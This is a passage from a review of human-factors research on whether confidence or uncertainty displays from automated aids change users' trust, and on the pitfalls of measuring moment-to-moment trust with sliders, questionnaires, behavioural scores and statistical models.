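This gives 65% for a strength of 0.2, 95% for a strength of 1 and 99.8% for a strength of 2.14. Strengths below 0.5 should occur on only about 14 trials in 100, but those trials should include about four of the aid's seven errors. Participants were right about 84% of the time on their own, so they would have been right about 96% of the time if they had accepted the aid's answer when the strength was above 0.5 and used their own judgement otherwise. With the aid's help, they were actually right about 90% of the time, which is worse than the aid did alone.

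Participants clearly didn't make good use of the number, but they may not have ignored it. Under Bartlett and McCarley's models, the number would improve even a perfect decision maker's sensitivity by only about 0.3, and the comparison between the first two experiments can't rule out an improvement of up to 0.27. A slight response to the number could easily go unnoticed, just as people's response to the labels in the vehicle task didn't show up in average performance.

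The low numbers were also rare. A participant in the main block would have seen about 14 of them, and on the other 86 trials the aid was right 97% of the time. When an aid is this reliable, a confidence signal can rarely change anyone's decision, and people have few chances to learn what a low number means.

A value like "2.14" may be hard to interpret, but that can't be the whole explanation. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) presented the aid's evidence in several other formats. Some participants saw a likelihood ratio, such as 39:1, and others saw a percentage, a verbal expression of confidence, or words combined with a graphic. Performance was similar with all of these formats and remained well below the ideal.

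Display format affected reliance in an experiment by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, which Du and colleagues describe. The experiment tested four displays for a combat identification aid. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the aid's reliability with its identification of the soldier than when it showed the two separately. This suggests that people may neglect a confidence signal if they have to look for it, but the result concerns reliance and sensitivity, not trust.

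### Four levels and 18 people

Alarm levels should be easier to use than a number like 2.14, because people only have to recognise a word or a colour. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested a four-level alarm with 18 graduate students searching baggage images for knives, guns and other forbidden items. Six students used an aid that was right on 70% of images, six used one that was right on 80%, and six used one that was right on 90%. Each student completed 100 trials with a binary alarm ("Danger" or "Safe"), 100 with the four-level alarm, which added "Warning" and "Possible safe", and 100 with a system that hid the images it judged safe.

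After each block, students filled in a questionnaire on five aspects of trust, including how reliable and how competent the aid seemed. Zhou compared the three systems on each aspect at each level of reliability, in 15 tests. Only one was significant, for perceived reliability when the aid was 90% reliable (p = 0.025), and chance alone would produce about one such result. The system that hid images got the highest rating in that test, so the result doesn't show a difference between the binary and four-level alarms.

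The remaining differences do not form a clear pattern. The four-level alarm had the highest ratings for competence, faith and perceived reliability at 70%, but the binary alarm had the highest ratings on every measure at 80%. Zhou acknowledges that the experiment was probably too small to detect some effects. It rules out very few effects on trust, and it provides no evidence about moment-to-moment changes because students rated each system only once.

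Another problem is that the binary alarm overstated its confidence at 70% reliability, which may have made the four-level alarm seem better. Zhou defined "Danger" as a confident judgement in both alarms, but in the planned sequence of images, only 50% of the binary alarm's "Danger" messages were correct, compared with 69% of the four-level alarm's.

The performance results are stronger and suggest that extra levels can do harm. When the aid was 90% reliable, students were significantly better at finding forbidden items with the binary alarm than with the four-level alarm. Their sensitivity with the four-level alarm was 1.87, well below the aid's own 2.56. Zhou suggests that uncertain messages confuse people when the aid is almost always right. However, only 16 of the 100 images carried a "Warning" or "Possible safe" message. The drop in sensitivity corresponds to roughly ten extra errors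 per 100 images, which seems too many for those 16 messages alone to explain. The uncertain messages may have made students doubt the other messages too, or the result may be chance in a sample of six people.

### Rises and falls that cancel out

*The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* provides the clearest example of changes in trust that don't show up in an average. In the study, 30 licensed pharmacists checked whether the medicine in a bottle matched a reference image. An AI aid advised them to accept or reject each bottle and was right on 82 of 100 trials. Half of the pharmacists also saw a histogram of the AI's 50 probability estimates for the drug it had identified, which showed how certain it was.

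Averaged over the ratings that pharmacists gave after each trial, trust in the two groups differed by 6.6 points out of 100, which was not significant (p = 0.16). But the histogram significantly changed how trust moved after three of the four possible outcomes:

| What the AI did | Effect of the histogram on trust |
|---|---|
| Correctly approved a bottle | Trust rose more |
| Wrongly approved a bottle | Trust fell more |
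| Correctly rejected a bottle | Trust fell, but rose without the histogram |

A single questionnaire at the end might have led to a different conclusion, because the final ratings were higher with the histogram. The paper reports p = 0.04 for that difference, but this matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07.

The larger loss of trust after a wrong approval is evidence against the idea that confidence information softens the effect of mistakes. The evidence is weak because the AI wrongly approved only two bottles in the session. All the pharmacists saw the trials in the same order, so the result may reflect something peculiar to those two bottles or to when they appeared.

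Oddly, trust fell after a correct rejection. The histogram may have looked uncertain on those trials, leading pharmacists to trust the AI less even though its advice was right. Testing this would require sorting the trials by what the histogram showed as well as by outcome. The study provides good evidence that an uncertainty display can affect how trust changes, but not that trust rises and falls with the level of confidence displayed.

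### A disclosure that raised trust

Information about an aid's accuracy sometimes raises overall trust. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 people searched sonar images of the seafloor for mines. An aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. It was right on 83% of trials in both blocks of 100, with 6 false alarms and 11 misses in one block and 12 false alarms and 5 misses in the other. Before each block, the researchers told one group how often to expect false alarms. The other group knew only that the aid was imperfect.

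The informed group trusted the aid more (p = 0.04). Trust did not differ significantly in either group between the blocks with few and many false alarms. So disclosing the error rate seems to have raised trust regardless of what the rate was.

The disclosure made the aid sound worse than it was. Participants were told in the script to expect false alarms on 12% or 24% of trials, but those were the rates for images without mines. Such images made up half of the total, so the true rates across all trials were 6% and 12%. People who heard an exaggerated false alarm rate still trusted the aid more than people who heard no rate. Perhaps they appreciated the candour, or the uninformed group imagined something even worse. The results fit either explanation.

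Unlike Du and colleagues, Knocton and colleagues gave no feedback after the training block. Participants were new to sonar images and often couldn't tell whether the aid was right, so the researchers' description was one of the few things they had to go on. With feedback after every trial, people can judge the aid by its record instead.

In Guo and Yang's model, feedback could quickly outweigh an initial statement. Suppose that a favourable description raises a supervisor's starting trust from 0.60 to 0.80, and that her rating rests on 100 units of experience in either case. If the aid is then right on 37 of 50 trials, and the weights are the same as earlier (20 for a success and 50 for a failure), her trust would be 0.54 without the description and 0.55 with it, so the initial gap of 20 points would shrink to about one.

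Other results partly fit this explanation. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people feedback after every recommendation in another version of the vehicle task. People trusted the aid more when it was 90% reliable than when it was 65% reliable. A more detailed account of the aid's calculations improved decisions and usability ratings, but the researchers report no gain in trust.

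But the lasting gap between the two groups in Holland and Neyedli's experiment suggests that feedback does not always erase first impressions. Those impressions may have been stronger because they came from using the assistant rather than from a description of it. Nobody has yet tested the role of feedback directly by giving people the same confidence display with and without feedback.

### Which conditions have researchers tested?

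The differences between these experiments suggest several conditions that may determine whether a confidence display affects trust. Researchers have tested most of these conditions, but they usually measured decisions rather than trust.

| Condition | Direct test | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the signal | None | – |
| Calibration | Li and Steyvers | Predictions of whether the aid was right |
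| Format | Bartlett and McCarley | Performance |
| Number of levels | Wiczorek and colleagues; Balaud and Manzey | Decisions |
| Chance to check | Wiczorek and Manzey | Trust and behaviour |
| Feedback | None with a confidence display | – |

Some displays may leave overall trust unchanged because their confidence levels span too narrow a range. Displays can be compared by converting each level into odds that the aid is right. In the ship task, the middle of the lowest band was 67%, or odds of about 2 to 1, and the middle of the highest was 77.5%, or 3.4 to 1, so the odds rose by a factor of only 1.7. They rose by a factor of 6 between the two vehicle labels, and by a factor of 18 between the warnings and alarms in the chemical plant, where people who couldn't check the signals treated the two levels very differently.

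The response grew with the range in these three experiments, but they also differ in almost every other way. For example, only the chemical plant participants could not see the underlying evidence. The comparison also concerns behaviour, not trust. People may need a wide range to notice a difference between signals, but noticing it doesn't mean their trust will change.

The ship display was badly calibrated because its range was too narrow, but a well-calibrated display can also have a narrow range. If an aid is right on 70% of its lowest-confidence recommendations and 80% of its highest-confidence ones, a calibrated display will show those figures, and supervisors may reasonably take little notice of the difference. A designer could make supervisors respond more by exaggerating the difference, but they would then follow some advice too readily and reject other advice too often.

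The chance to check alerts is the only condition in the table that researchers have tested by asking people how much they trust a graded display. Wiczorek and Manzey's ratings give some support to Tatasciore and colleagues' view that people who can verify advice depend less on a confidence signal. The likelihood alarm's trust advantage narrowed among participants who could check alerts, perhaps because they came to judge each alarm by what they found.

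So many of the results may be null partly because participants could examine the ships, the vehicles' routes, the drones' photographs, the coloured dots and the X-ray images for themselves. Disclosure did raise trust in the experiment by Knocton and colleagues, where participants could also see the sonar images, but such images are of limited use to someone who can't interpret them. A trained sonar operator might have spotted the aid's mistakes without help and paid less attention to the disclosure.

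## What do repeated trust ratings measure?

Most of the evidence on momentary trust comes from a single question that participants answer repeatedly with a slider. The answers reflect trust and also how the last trial turned out, how participants interpret the question and how often they have to answer it. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed experiments on trust calibration and found that the choice of measure often limits what an experiment can show about a display or other intervention.

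### One question or twelve

In the memory task by Yang and colleagues, the slider ran from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely". A single question is practical because it takes little time. Participants in the laboratory needed about nine minutes for all 40 trials, or 13 seconds per trial. With a twelve-item questionnaire after every trial, each participant would have had to give 480 answers.

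The same participants filled in two longer questionnaires after the last trial. One was adapted from Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) and has twelve statements. Five of them are negative, for example that the aid is deceptive or that its actions will have a harmful outcome. The other seven concern qualities such as integrity, dependability and familiarity. The second questionnaire, adapted from Muir and Moray (1996), has eight items on such matters as how well the aid does its job, how predictable it is from moment to moment, and how much faith the person has that it will cope with other situations. The average scores were:

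| Aid's reliability | Slider after trial 40 | Jian and others | Muir and Moray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 | 72.1 |

All three measures rose with the aid's reliability. About two thirds of the slider's rise came between 70% and 80% reliability, while most of the rise on both questionnaires came between 80% and 90%. Each group had only about 25 people, so chance may explain some of this difference. Relative to the spread of the answers, the slider followed reliability about as closely as the Muir and Moray questionnaire did (t = 4.91 and 5.10) and more closely than the Jian questionnaire (t = 3.60). A single question therefore seems to be a reasonable substitute for a long questionnaire, at least for detecting differences in reliability.

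Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a single item may miss some dimensions of trust. This matters for graded signals because a supervisor can trust the signal but distrust the aid. Muir and Moray's original questionnaire had an item on trust in the aid's display, which would come close to measuring trust in the signal. Yang and colleagues left it out, which was reasonable because their aid displayed only "left" or "right".

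A long questionnaire can also hide a difference if researchers reduce it to one score. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the Jian questionnaire with 1,485 people who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. The answers fitted two scales, one for trust and one for distrust, better than a single scale. A combined score could therefore stay the same if a "warning" made a supervisor both warier of the detector and more convinced that it is dependable.

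Other evidence suggests that sliders and questionnaires don't measure quite the same thing. In *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics* (2023), participants rated their trust in an AI assistant after every trial, and these ratings were only weakly related to scores on a questionnaire about trust in automation. One of the measures may be poor, or trust in one assistant on one trial may have little to do with a person's broader view of it. Either way, comparing studies that use different measures is risky.

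### How often to ask

Participants gave ratings after every trial in the memory task and the 2017 drone study, every five trials in the experiment by Du and colleagues, and every ten in the one by Holland and Neyedli. In *TIP* (2023), participants worked in pairs with two drones and gave ratings after each of 15 sessions, each with ten locations to search. Yang and colleagues also describe an experiment by Manzey and others with about 20 correct recommendations, one or two failures and only five ratings.

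Less frequent ratings interrupt the task less, but they combine the effects of several trials. Suppose a correct recommendation raises trust by 1.5 points and a mistake lowers it by 4.3, as was typical in the memory task. Over ten trials with a 70% reliable aid, seven gains add 10.5 points and three losses subtract 12.9. A rating after the tenth trial would show a drop of 2.4 points, although the individual rises and falls total 23.4 points. If five of those trials came with high confidence and five with low, the rating couldn't show how each group affected trust.

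Another option is to let people change their rating whenever they like. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024) gave 65 people a slider beneath a live view of a simulated robot arm on the International Space Station. The arm moved coloured cubes to a rack under one of two "algorithms", one that always placed the cubes correctly and one that misplaced them half the time. The researchers hoped that the timing of each rating would indicate what had caused it.

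When people gave their ratings depended mainly on how far the robot had got with its task, and little on whether it placed the cube correctly or how much they trusted it. In a survey afterwards, participants said they had based their ratings on the robot's performance or the outcome of the task. A voluntary slider may therefore be a poor way to catch a reaction to a confidence signal, since many people will wait to see what happens before moving it. The slider also stayed where participants had left it, so an unchanged rating could mean that their trust was steady or that they had forgotten about the slider.

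### The area under the trust curve

Once participants have rated their trust many times, researchers need a way to summarise the ratings. The area under the trust curve is one. If the ratings are joined by straight lines on a graph, the average height of the line over n trials is

Area (average) = [1/(n − 1)] × Σ [Trust(i − 1) + Trust(i)]/2, summed over i = 2, 3, …, n

Each term is the average of two neighbouring ratings. The result is almost the same as the plain average of all the ratings, except that the first and last count half as much as the others. The following ratings are invented:

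| Supervisor | Ratings after five trials | Last rating | Average area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses trust | 90, 85, 80, 70, 60 | 60 | 77.5 |
| Gains trust | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Swings | 90, 65, 90, 65, 90 | 90 | 77.5 |

The first two supervisors end at 60, so a single question at the end would make them look alike. Their average areas are 77.5 and 40, because one trusted the aid for most of the session and the other didn't.

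In the 2017 drone study, Yang and colleagues wanted to measure what they called "trust of entirety", meaning trust across a person's whole experience with the automation. They concluded that the average area captures this better than the usual questionnaire after the experiment. This is partly true by definition, because an average over the session reflects the whole session better than an answer given at one point in it. A researcher who wants to know whether a supervisor will switch the aid on tomorrow may care more about her final level of trust.

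Questionnaires given only at the end are also a doubtful summary of trust during a run. Desai and colleagues, who studied shared control of a robot, point out that they mask changes during the run and are open to primacy and recency effects, in which the first and last events count more than those in between. In experiments with robots, a failure near the end of a task can lower final trust more than the same failure earlier on. A false "danger" on one of the last trials could therefore lower the questionnaire rating of the whole display.

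In *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf report that trust rose and then returned to its starting level among people who received explanations from an intelligent system, while it fell among those who did not. Comparing only the first and last measurements would miss the temporary rise in the group that received explanations.

But the area doesn't show momentary changes. In the table, the supervisor whose trust swings by 25 points on every trial has the same average area as the one whose trust declines steadily.

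### When the rating comes after the result

Participants usually rate their trust after they learn the result of a trial. When the signal is calibrated, high-confidence advice is right more often, so trust can appear to depend on the signal even when it depends only on the result.

Take the labels from the vehicle task, where "highly confident" advice was right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" advice 60%. Suppose that supervisors ignore the labels completely and react only to the result, with the same gain of 1.5 points and loss of 4.3. The average change in trust on each kind of trial would be:

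- highly confident: 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 4.3 = +0.9
- somewhat confident: 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 4.3 = −0.8

A researcher comparing the two averages would find that trust rose after high-confidence labels and fell after low-confidence ones, even though nobody had read them.

Comparing only trials with the same result removes this problem, but doesn't show whether trust changed before or after the supervisor learned the result.

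In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024), participants rated their trust in an automated partner after seeing the right answer and their own score. The researchers say it is unclear whether trust had changed during the trial at all, because the experiment made participants think about trust when it asked for the rating. Some participants may have formed an opinion only when they had to report one.

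### Being asked may change the answer

Dekarske and colleagues also believe that trust surveys make people more critical. Someone who has to say whether she trusts a machine may start to wonder whether she should. This is plausible, but they did not test it, because everyone in their experiment answered the same questions after every trial.

At least one research team has used questions about trust to influence participants. In *Trust-UBA* (2020), a collection of recordings for studying how trust shows in speech, the researchers led participants to expect a good or a poor virtual assistant before they worked with it. Short surveys after questions 6, 12 and 18 were meant both to measure trust and to refresh that expectation. Here too, every group took the surveys, so it isn't clear how much difference they made.

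Asking for trust ratings repeatedly could make trust seem to change more or less than it does in a study of graded signals. Participants who see a display change from trial to trial, and rate their trust on a slider each time, may guess that their ratings should change as well. Others may settle on an answer and repeat it to finish the session faster. Question order could also affect the ratings. Participants in the 2017 drone study rated both the drones' reliability and their own trust, and if the reliability question came first, it may have led them to base their trust on reliability more than they otherwise would.

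Asking supervisors to keep rating their trust also takes their time and attention. Guo and Yang give this as a reason to predict a busy supervisor's trust with a model instead.

### Instructions to judge all trials so far

If participants take an instruction like the one from Du and colleagues literally, their rating becomes a running average, and each new trial matters less than the one before. Let x be the rating that the latest trial would deserve by itself. The change in the running average on trial n is

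[x − average so far] / n

Suppose the average so far is 70 and a false alarm deserves a rating of 20. The false alarm lowers the rating by 5 points on trial 10, but by only 1 point on trial 50. Any effect of a graded signal would shrink at the same rate.

People may rate the detector's whole record even if nobody tells them to, because "How much do you trust the detector?" sounds like a question about that record. This offers another explanation for the finding that trust stabilises with experience. Guo and Yang's model, in which trust is a kind of running average, fits most people's ratings well, but that could be because their trust settles down or because they take the question as a request for a summary. Asking "How much do you trust the detector right now?" might reduce the ambiguity, and an experimenter could test this by giving each wording to half of the participants.

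### Ceilings and neighbouring ratings

In the memory task, a person one standard deviation above the 90% group's average ended at 97 on the slider. A correct recommendation could hardly raise a rating that high, whatever its label. A display that people like from the start leaves less room for ratings to rise, so it may seem to make trust less responsive.

Guo and Yang chose the Beta distribution partly because it stays between 0 and 1, whereas a normal distribution can go past both ends. This keeps the predictions within the scale, but it can't recover a rise in trust that participants couldn't report because their rating was already at the top.

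Ratings on neighbouring trials are also closely related, because trust carries over and because people remember where they put the slider. A session with 100 ratings therefore contains much less information than 100 ratings from different people. If neighbouring ratings have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation fades steadily for trials further apart, the amount of independent information about a supervisor's average trust is roughly

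100 × (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9) = 5.3 ratings

An analysis that treats all 100 ratings as independent will greatly overstate the certainty of its results, and may find an effect of a display where there is none.

Taking differences between ratings removes most of this carry-over, but it also links successive trust adjustments, because each rating is the end of one adjustment and the start of the next. If a participant accidentally marks one rating 5 points too high, the data will show a rise of 5 points followed by a fall of 5, even if her trust never changed.

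### Why differences are noisier than ratings

A hand slip is a small example of measurement error. The measurement reliability of a rating is the share of its variance (the square of the standard deviation) that comes from real differences between people and not from such errors. It has nothing to do with the reliability of the aid. If two ratings have the same variance and the same measurement reliability, then

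Reliability of the difference = (reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

where the correlation is the one between the two ratings. For example, suppose that each rating has a reliability of 0.95, which is excellent, and that neighbouring ratings have a correlation of 0.90. The reliability of the trust adjustment is then

(0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.50

To see why, suppose each rating has a variance of 100, of which 95 is real and 5 is error. Subtracting one rating from the other removes most of the real variance, because people with high trust on one trial mostly have high trust on the next. If the covariance between the two ratings is 90, the variance of the difference is 100 + 100 − 2 × 90 = 20. The errors on the two trials are unrelated, so their variances add up to 5 + 5 = 10, which is half the variance of the difference.

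The more steady trust is, the worse this gets:

| Correlation between neighbouring ratings | Reliability of the difference |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.94 | 0.17 |

The measurement error in a single trust adjustment can easily be larger than the effect. With a standard deviation of 20 points between people and a reliability of 0.95, the error has a standard deviation of about 6 points, while the average adjustment in the memory task was between 1 and 5 points. One supervisor's change on one trial is therefore weak evidence that their trust changed.

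Averages are much more precise, because errors in different directions cancel out. This is why Yang and colleagues could find clear effects of right and wrong advice. Trust can also change even when reliability is low. If a false "danger" lowered every supervisor's trust by exactly 5 points, the adjustment's reliability would be zero because supervisors wouldn't really differ, but the average drop would still be easy to detect. Noise is a bigger problem for claims about individuals, such as that one supervisor reacts to the labels and another doesn't, or that people with a certain personality react more. It is also a problem for rare events like false dangers, where there are few trials to average.

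### What time-series and multilevel models add

A multilevel model estimates an average effect for everyone together with each person's own departure from it. Guo (2026), in *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a master's thesis, uses a Bayesian version to follow trust over three phases while allowing for repeated ratings and differences between people. A simple model of this kind for a graded signal might be

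Trust(i) = a + φ Trust(i − 1) + s High(i) + c Correct(i) + d High(i) Correct(i) + error

High is 1 when the aid is highly confident and 0 otherwise, and Correct is 1 when its advice is right and 0 otherwise. The coefficient s is how much higher trust is after a highly confident mistake than after a less confident one, given the same trust beforehand, and s + d is the same difference for correct advice. Each supervisor has her own values of a, s, c and d. When she has few relevant trials, the model pulls her estimates towards the group average, which stops noisy data from making her look unusual.

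Time-series models describe the links between neighbouring trials in more detail. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi used one called ARIMAX. Their 80 participants searched a hidden grid for circles of an unusual kind while an automated searcher did the same. The searcher then reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the circles it had found, depending on the searcher's colour. Participants did not know these percentages but could learn them. One group had different searchers from trial to trial, and the other had the same one for a block of 21 trials. After each of 63 trials, all participants rated the searcher's reliability, their trust in it and their familiarity with its strategy.

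The researchers started with an ordinary regression that predicted trust only from the percentage the searcher reported. In the group with changing searchers, the regression's errors on one trial were related to its errors up to three trials earlier, so it was missing something that carried over between trials. ARIMAX accounts for this by predicting what the regression left unexplained from recent values of that unexplained part and from recent prediction errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error fell from 0.097 to 0.067 in the group with changing searchers, and from 0.062 to 0.048 in the other group.

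The improvement largely disappeared when the researchers used the model from one group to predict the other. The error was 0.094 in the group with changing searchers, hardly better than the regression, and 0.067 in the other group, slightly worse than the regression. Much of the time-series part seems to reflect the order of the trials in each group. These errors appear to be for the group's average rating on each trial. The standard errors in the regressions imply that predictions of one person's rating were typically off by about 0.3.

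The size of a change in trust is also hard to judge, because the researchers rescaled each person's ratings so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. A participant whose ratings only moved between 5 and 6 on the nine-point scale would then look as changeable as one who used the whole scale.

Kaneko and Yamada (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation*, instead used dynamic structural equation modelling. This method represents causes and effects as a diagram of arrows, estimates the strength of each arrow, and repeats the diagram for every time step. Some of the quantities can be latent, meaning nobody observes them directly. In their diagram, the AI's performance and a cue that warns people about trusting the AI too much both influence trust. Trust then influences whether the person leaves the task to the AI.

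In an earlier experiment, 194 people looked for potholes with help from a drone that became less accurate halfway through. On data from that experiment, the model predicted with 90% accuracy whether a person would trust the drone too much at the next step, compared with 57–59% for models that used only past values of the same series. Its predictions of too much trust were always right, but it missed 28% of the cases. In a driving task with 49 people, its accuracy was 98%, compared with 83–85% for the other models.

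These results are more informative about prediction than about trust. Kaneko and Yamada's model used information about the AI's and the person's performance that the simpler models did not, and in the pothole task they tested it on the same data they used to estimate it. They also define trust as a person's estimate of how often the AI succeeds, which Lee and See would call a belief. They identified excessive trust from behaviour, which in the driving task, for instance, meant not intervening when the AI drove worse than a person would.

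Still, the diagram could be useful for graded signals, because it can include one arrow from the signal to trust and another from the signal directly to behaviour. Estimating both requires data in which the two effects can be separated. In the model, the warning cue had a positive effect on trust, although it was meant to make people more careful. People received the cue only after behaving as if they trusted the drone too much, so the arrow may reflect who got the cue rather than how it affected them. An experimenter can avoid this by assigning signals to trials at random.

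### A design with two ratings per trial

Separating the signal's effect on trust from the result's effect would require supervisors to rate their trust after seeing the signal and again after learning the result. The invented averages below show what a single rating can miss. Trust starts at 60 in each case.

| Signal and result | After the signal | After the result |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence, right | 66 | 63 |
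| High confidence, wrong | 66 | 55 |
| Low confidence, right | 57 | 62 |
| Low confidence, wrong | 57 | 55 |

A mistake labeled confident lowered trust by 11 points, and one labeled doubtful lowered it by 2. A researcher who saw only the last column would conclude that the label makes no difference after a mistake, since trust ends at 55 either way. If the signal affected decisions but not trust, the middle column would show 60 throughout.

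Confidence and correctness also have to vary independently enough for all four combinations to occur often. If they were completely independent, however, the labels would mean nothing and participants would learn to ignore them. The vehicle task by Tatasciore and colleagues is a better compromise. Its labels were calibrated, yet even the rarest combination, a high-confidence mistake, occurred ten times per person in 200 trials. An extra rating would also disturb participants less than in the drone task, where trials are much shorter.

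If the first rating is a slider marked "trust", a supervisor who has just read "highly confident" may simply repeat the label. It would help to ask her separately how likely this recommendation is to be right and how much she trusts the Recommender in general. If only her answer about the recommendation follows the label, the signal has changed her expectation but not her trust in the Recommender.

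Asking two questions in the middle of every trial and another at the end would require 600 answers over 200 trials, so the effect of being asked is a serious concern. A second group should therefore give ratings on only 20 trials, chosen at random so that participants can't prepare for them. Comparing both groups' ratings on those trials would show whether frequent questions raise or lower trust. Their decisions can be compared on all 200 trials. If the group that answers more often also rejects more advice, the questions have probably made people more critical, as Dekarske and colleagues suspected. Leaving out the main group's first rating on a random half of the trials would also show whether a rating before the result changes the one after it.

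## Can trust be tracked without asking the supervisor?

Researchers can estimate trust without interrupting the supervisor with questions. They can use what she does, how well the aid has performed, or measures such as eye movements and brain waves. So far, none of these methods has shown whether a confidence signal changes trust, because their models either treat the supervisor's choices as if they were trust or leave out the confidence signal.

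### Behaviour as a substitute for ratings

A computer can record whether a supervisor follows an alert, doesn't intervene when an aid is silent, looks at the raw data or takes a long time to answer. Any of these might indicate trust, but which one matters depends on the task. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of driving automation, gives the example of a driver who trusts the car and so keeps the automation on and monitors the driving less.

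These behaviours also have other causes. People may check an alert simply because they can, as Wiczorek and Manzey's participants did. A slow answer may mean that the supervisor doubts the advice, that the problem is hard, or that another task needs her attention.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviews experiments that measured both trust and dependence, which means using an aid or following its advice. The average correlation between the two across people was low, and *Transparent systems, opaque results*, which Wickens co-wrote, describes it as not significant. Patton's (2023) dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists 25 correlations from an earlier version of the review. They range from −0.23 to 0.71, with an average of 0.15, and the highest comes from an experiment with only six people.

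A correlation of 0.15 between dependence and trust is of little practical use. If both measures follow bell curves, guesses based on dependence about whether a person's trust is above or below the median would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

But these correlations compare different people, whereas a study of momentary trust compares the same person at different times. Suppose one supervisor usually rates her trust at 80 and follows 60% of the advice, while another rates hers at 50 and follows 70%. Each might still follow more advice whenever her own trust rises. The low correlation is a good reason not to use behaviour to judge which of two people trusts an aid more, but it doesn't rule out using behaviour to track one person's trust over time.

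Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that varied the aid's reliability. Higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A researcher who estimated trust from dependence, assuming that both change at the same rate, would therefore underestimate how much trust had changed.

Dependence can also change when trust does not. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) gave 80 people an assistant for much the same colour task as in Holland and Neyedli's later experiment. The assistant's reliability again rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. Participants answered before seeing its recommendation and could then change their answer. Dependence was measured as how often they switched when the assistant disagreed with them. It tended to rise in one group and fall in the other,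 and these trends differed significantly. Trust ratings did not change significantly in either group.

Part of the change in dependence may come from how Holland and colleagues measured it. Suppose that a participant's first answer is right 75% of the time, whether or not the assistant is right. If the assistant is right half the time, the participant's first answer is right in three quarters of their disagreements, but if the assistant is always right, it is wrong in all of them. People are probably less sure of their wrong answers and more willing to change them, so they would switch more often with the better assistant even if they had no opinion of it.

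### A reliance score in a glass factory

In *User Trust Dynamics*, Yu, Conway and colleagues (2017) proposed a behavioural score that could stand in for trust ratings. Their 21 participants inspected drinking glasses in a simulated factory. On each trial, a warning light came on if the aid judged the glass faulty. The participant chose to pass or examine the glass, saw whether it was faulty, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Everyone did 30 trials with a perfect aid, then 30 each with aids that were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, in random order.

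The reliance score covers ten trials at a time:

Reliance score = |trials followed − trials opposed| / 10

Someone who follows the aid on eight trials and opposes it on two gets a score of 0.6. Someone who always does the opposite of what it recommends gets a score of 1, the same as someone who always follows it. Yu and colleagues defend this by arguing that both people base their decisions on the aid, but it means a high score can come from complete distrust.

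The correlation between the reliance score and rated trust was 0.98 for the 70% reliable aid, 0.67 for the 80% aid and 0.06 for the 90% aid. From about trial 19 on, when trust had mostly settled, the correlations were 0.76, 0.86 and 0.92 respectively. Yu and colleagues conclude that trust could be monitored in real time through behaviour.

This conclusion goes too far, because the correlations compare group averages and don't show that any one person's score followed that person's trust. Each point on the curves also averages ten trials, nine of which it shares with the next point, so the 21 points in each curve contain about as much information as three separate sets of ten trials. The late correlations use only about seven points. Two smooth curves that both drift downwards will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other.

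The task also suited a behavioural measure unusually well, because participants couldn't inspect the glass before deciding and so could rely only on the aid.

The reliance score works especially badly with a graded signal. Suppose an aid marks five of ten recommendations as confident and five as doubtful. A supervisor follows all the confident ones and does the opposite of all the doubtful ones, much as some pilots did in McGuirl and Sarter's experiment. Her reliance score is zero, even though she used the aid's output every time.

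One failure lowered trust ratings by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, two in a row by 0.32, and three in a row by 0.58, whereas repeated successes soon stopped raising them much. The growing losses contrast with the Beta model, in which each further failure lowers trust by less than the one before. However, runs of three failures were rare.

### Trust as a hidden state

In a more sophisticated approach, engineers model trust as a hidden state, which nobody observes directly but which makes some actions more likely than others. The model must specify how likely each action is in each state and how likely the supervisor is to move from one state to another. A computer can then keep updating its estimate of her state from her actions.

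If the aid can also act on that estimate, the model is called a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and what happens now. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues built one for a robot that estimates a human teammate's trust, predicts how its actions will change that trust, and chooses the actions that should help the team most in the long run.

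*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) applied the approach to transparency. A robot advised participants as they searched simulated buildings for gunmen. Before each search, participants chose light armour, which let them finish in 3 seconds, or heavy armour, which took 7 seconds. If they met gunmen while wearing light armour, they lost another 20 seconds to an injury. The robot surveyed each building first and recommended heavy armour if it found gunmen and light armour if it did not. Half of the buildings contained gunmen, and the robot was right 70% of the time, although participants did not know this figure.

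Each person completed three missions of 15 buildings, one at each level of transparency:

- Low: the robot reported whether gunmen were present and recommended a type of armour.
- Medium: the screen added a bar showing how much danger the robot had detected and whether this was above its threshold.
- High: the screen also added seven thermal images from inside the building.

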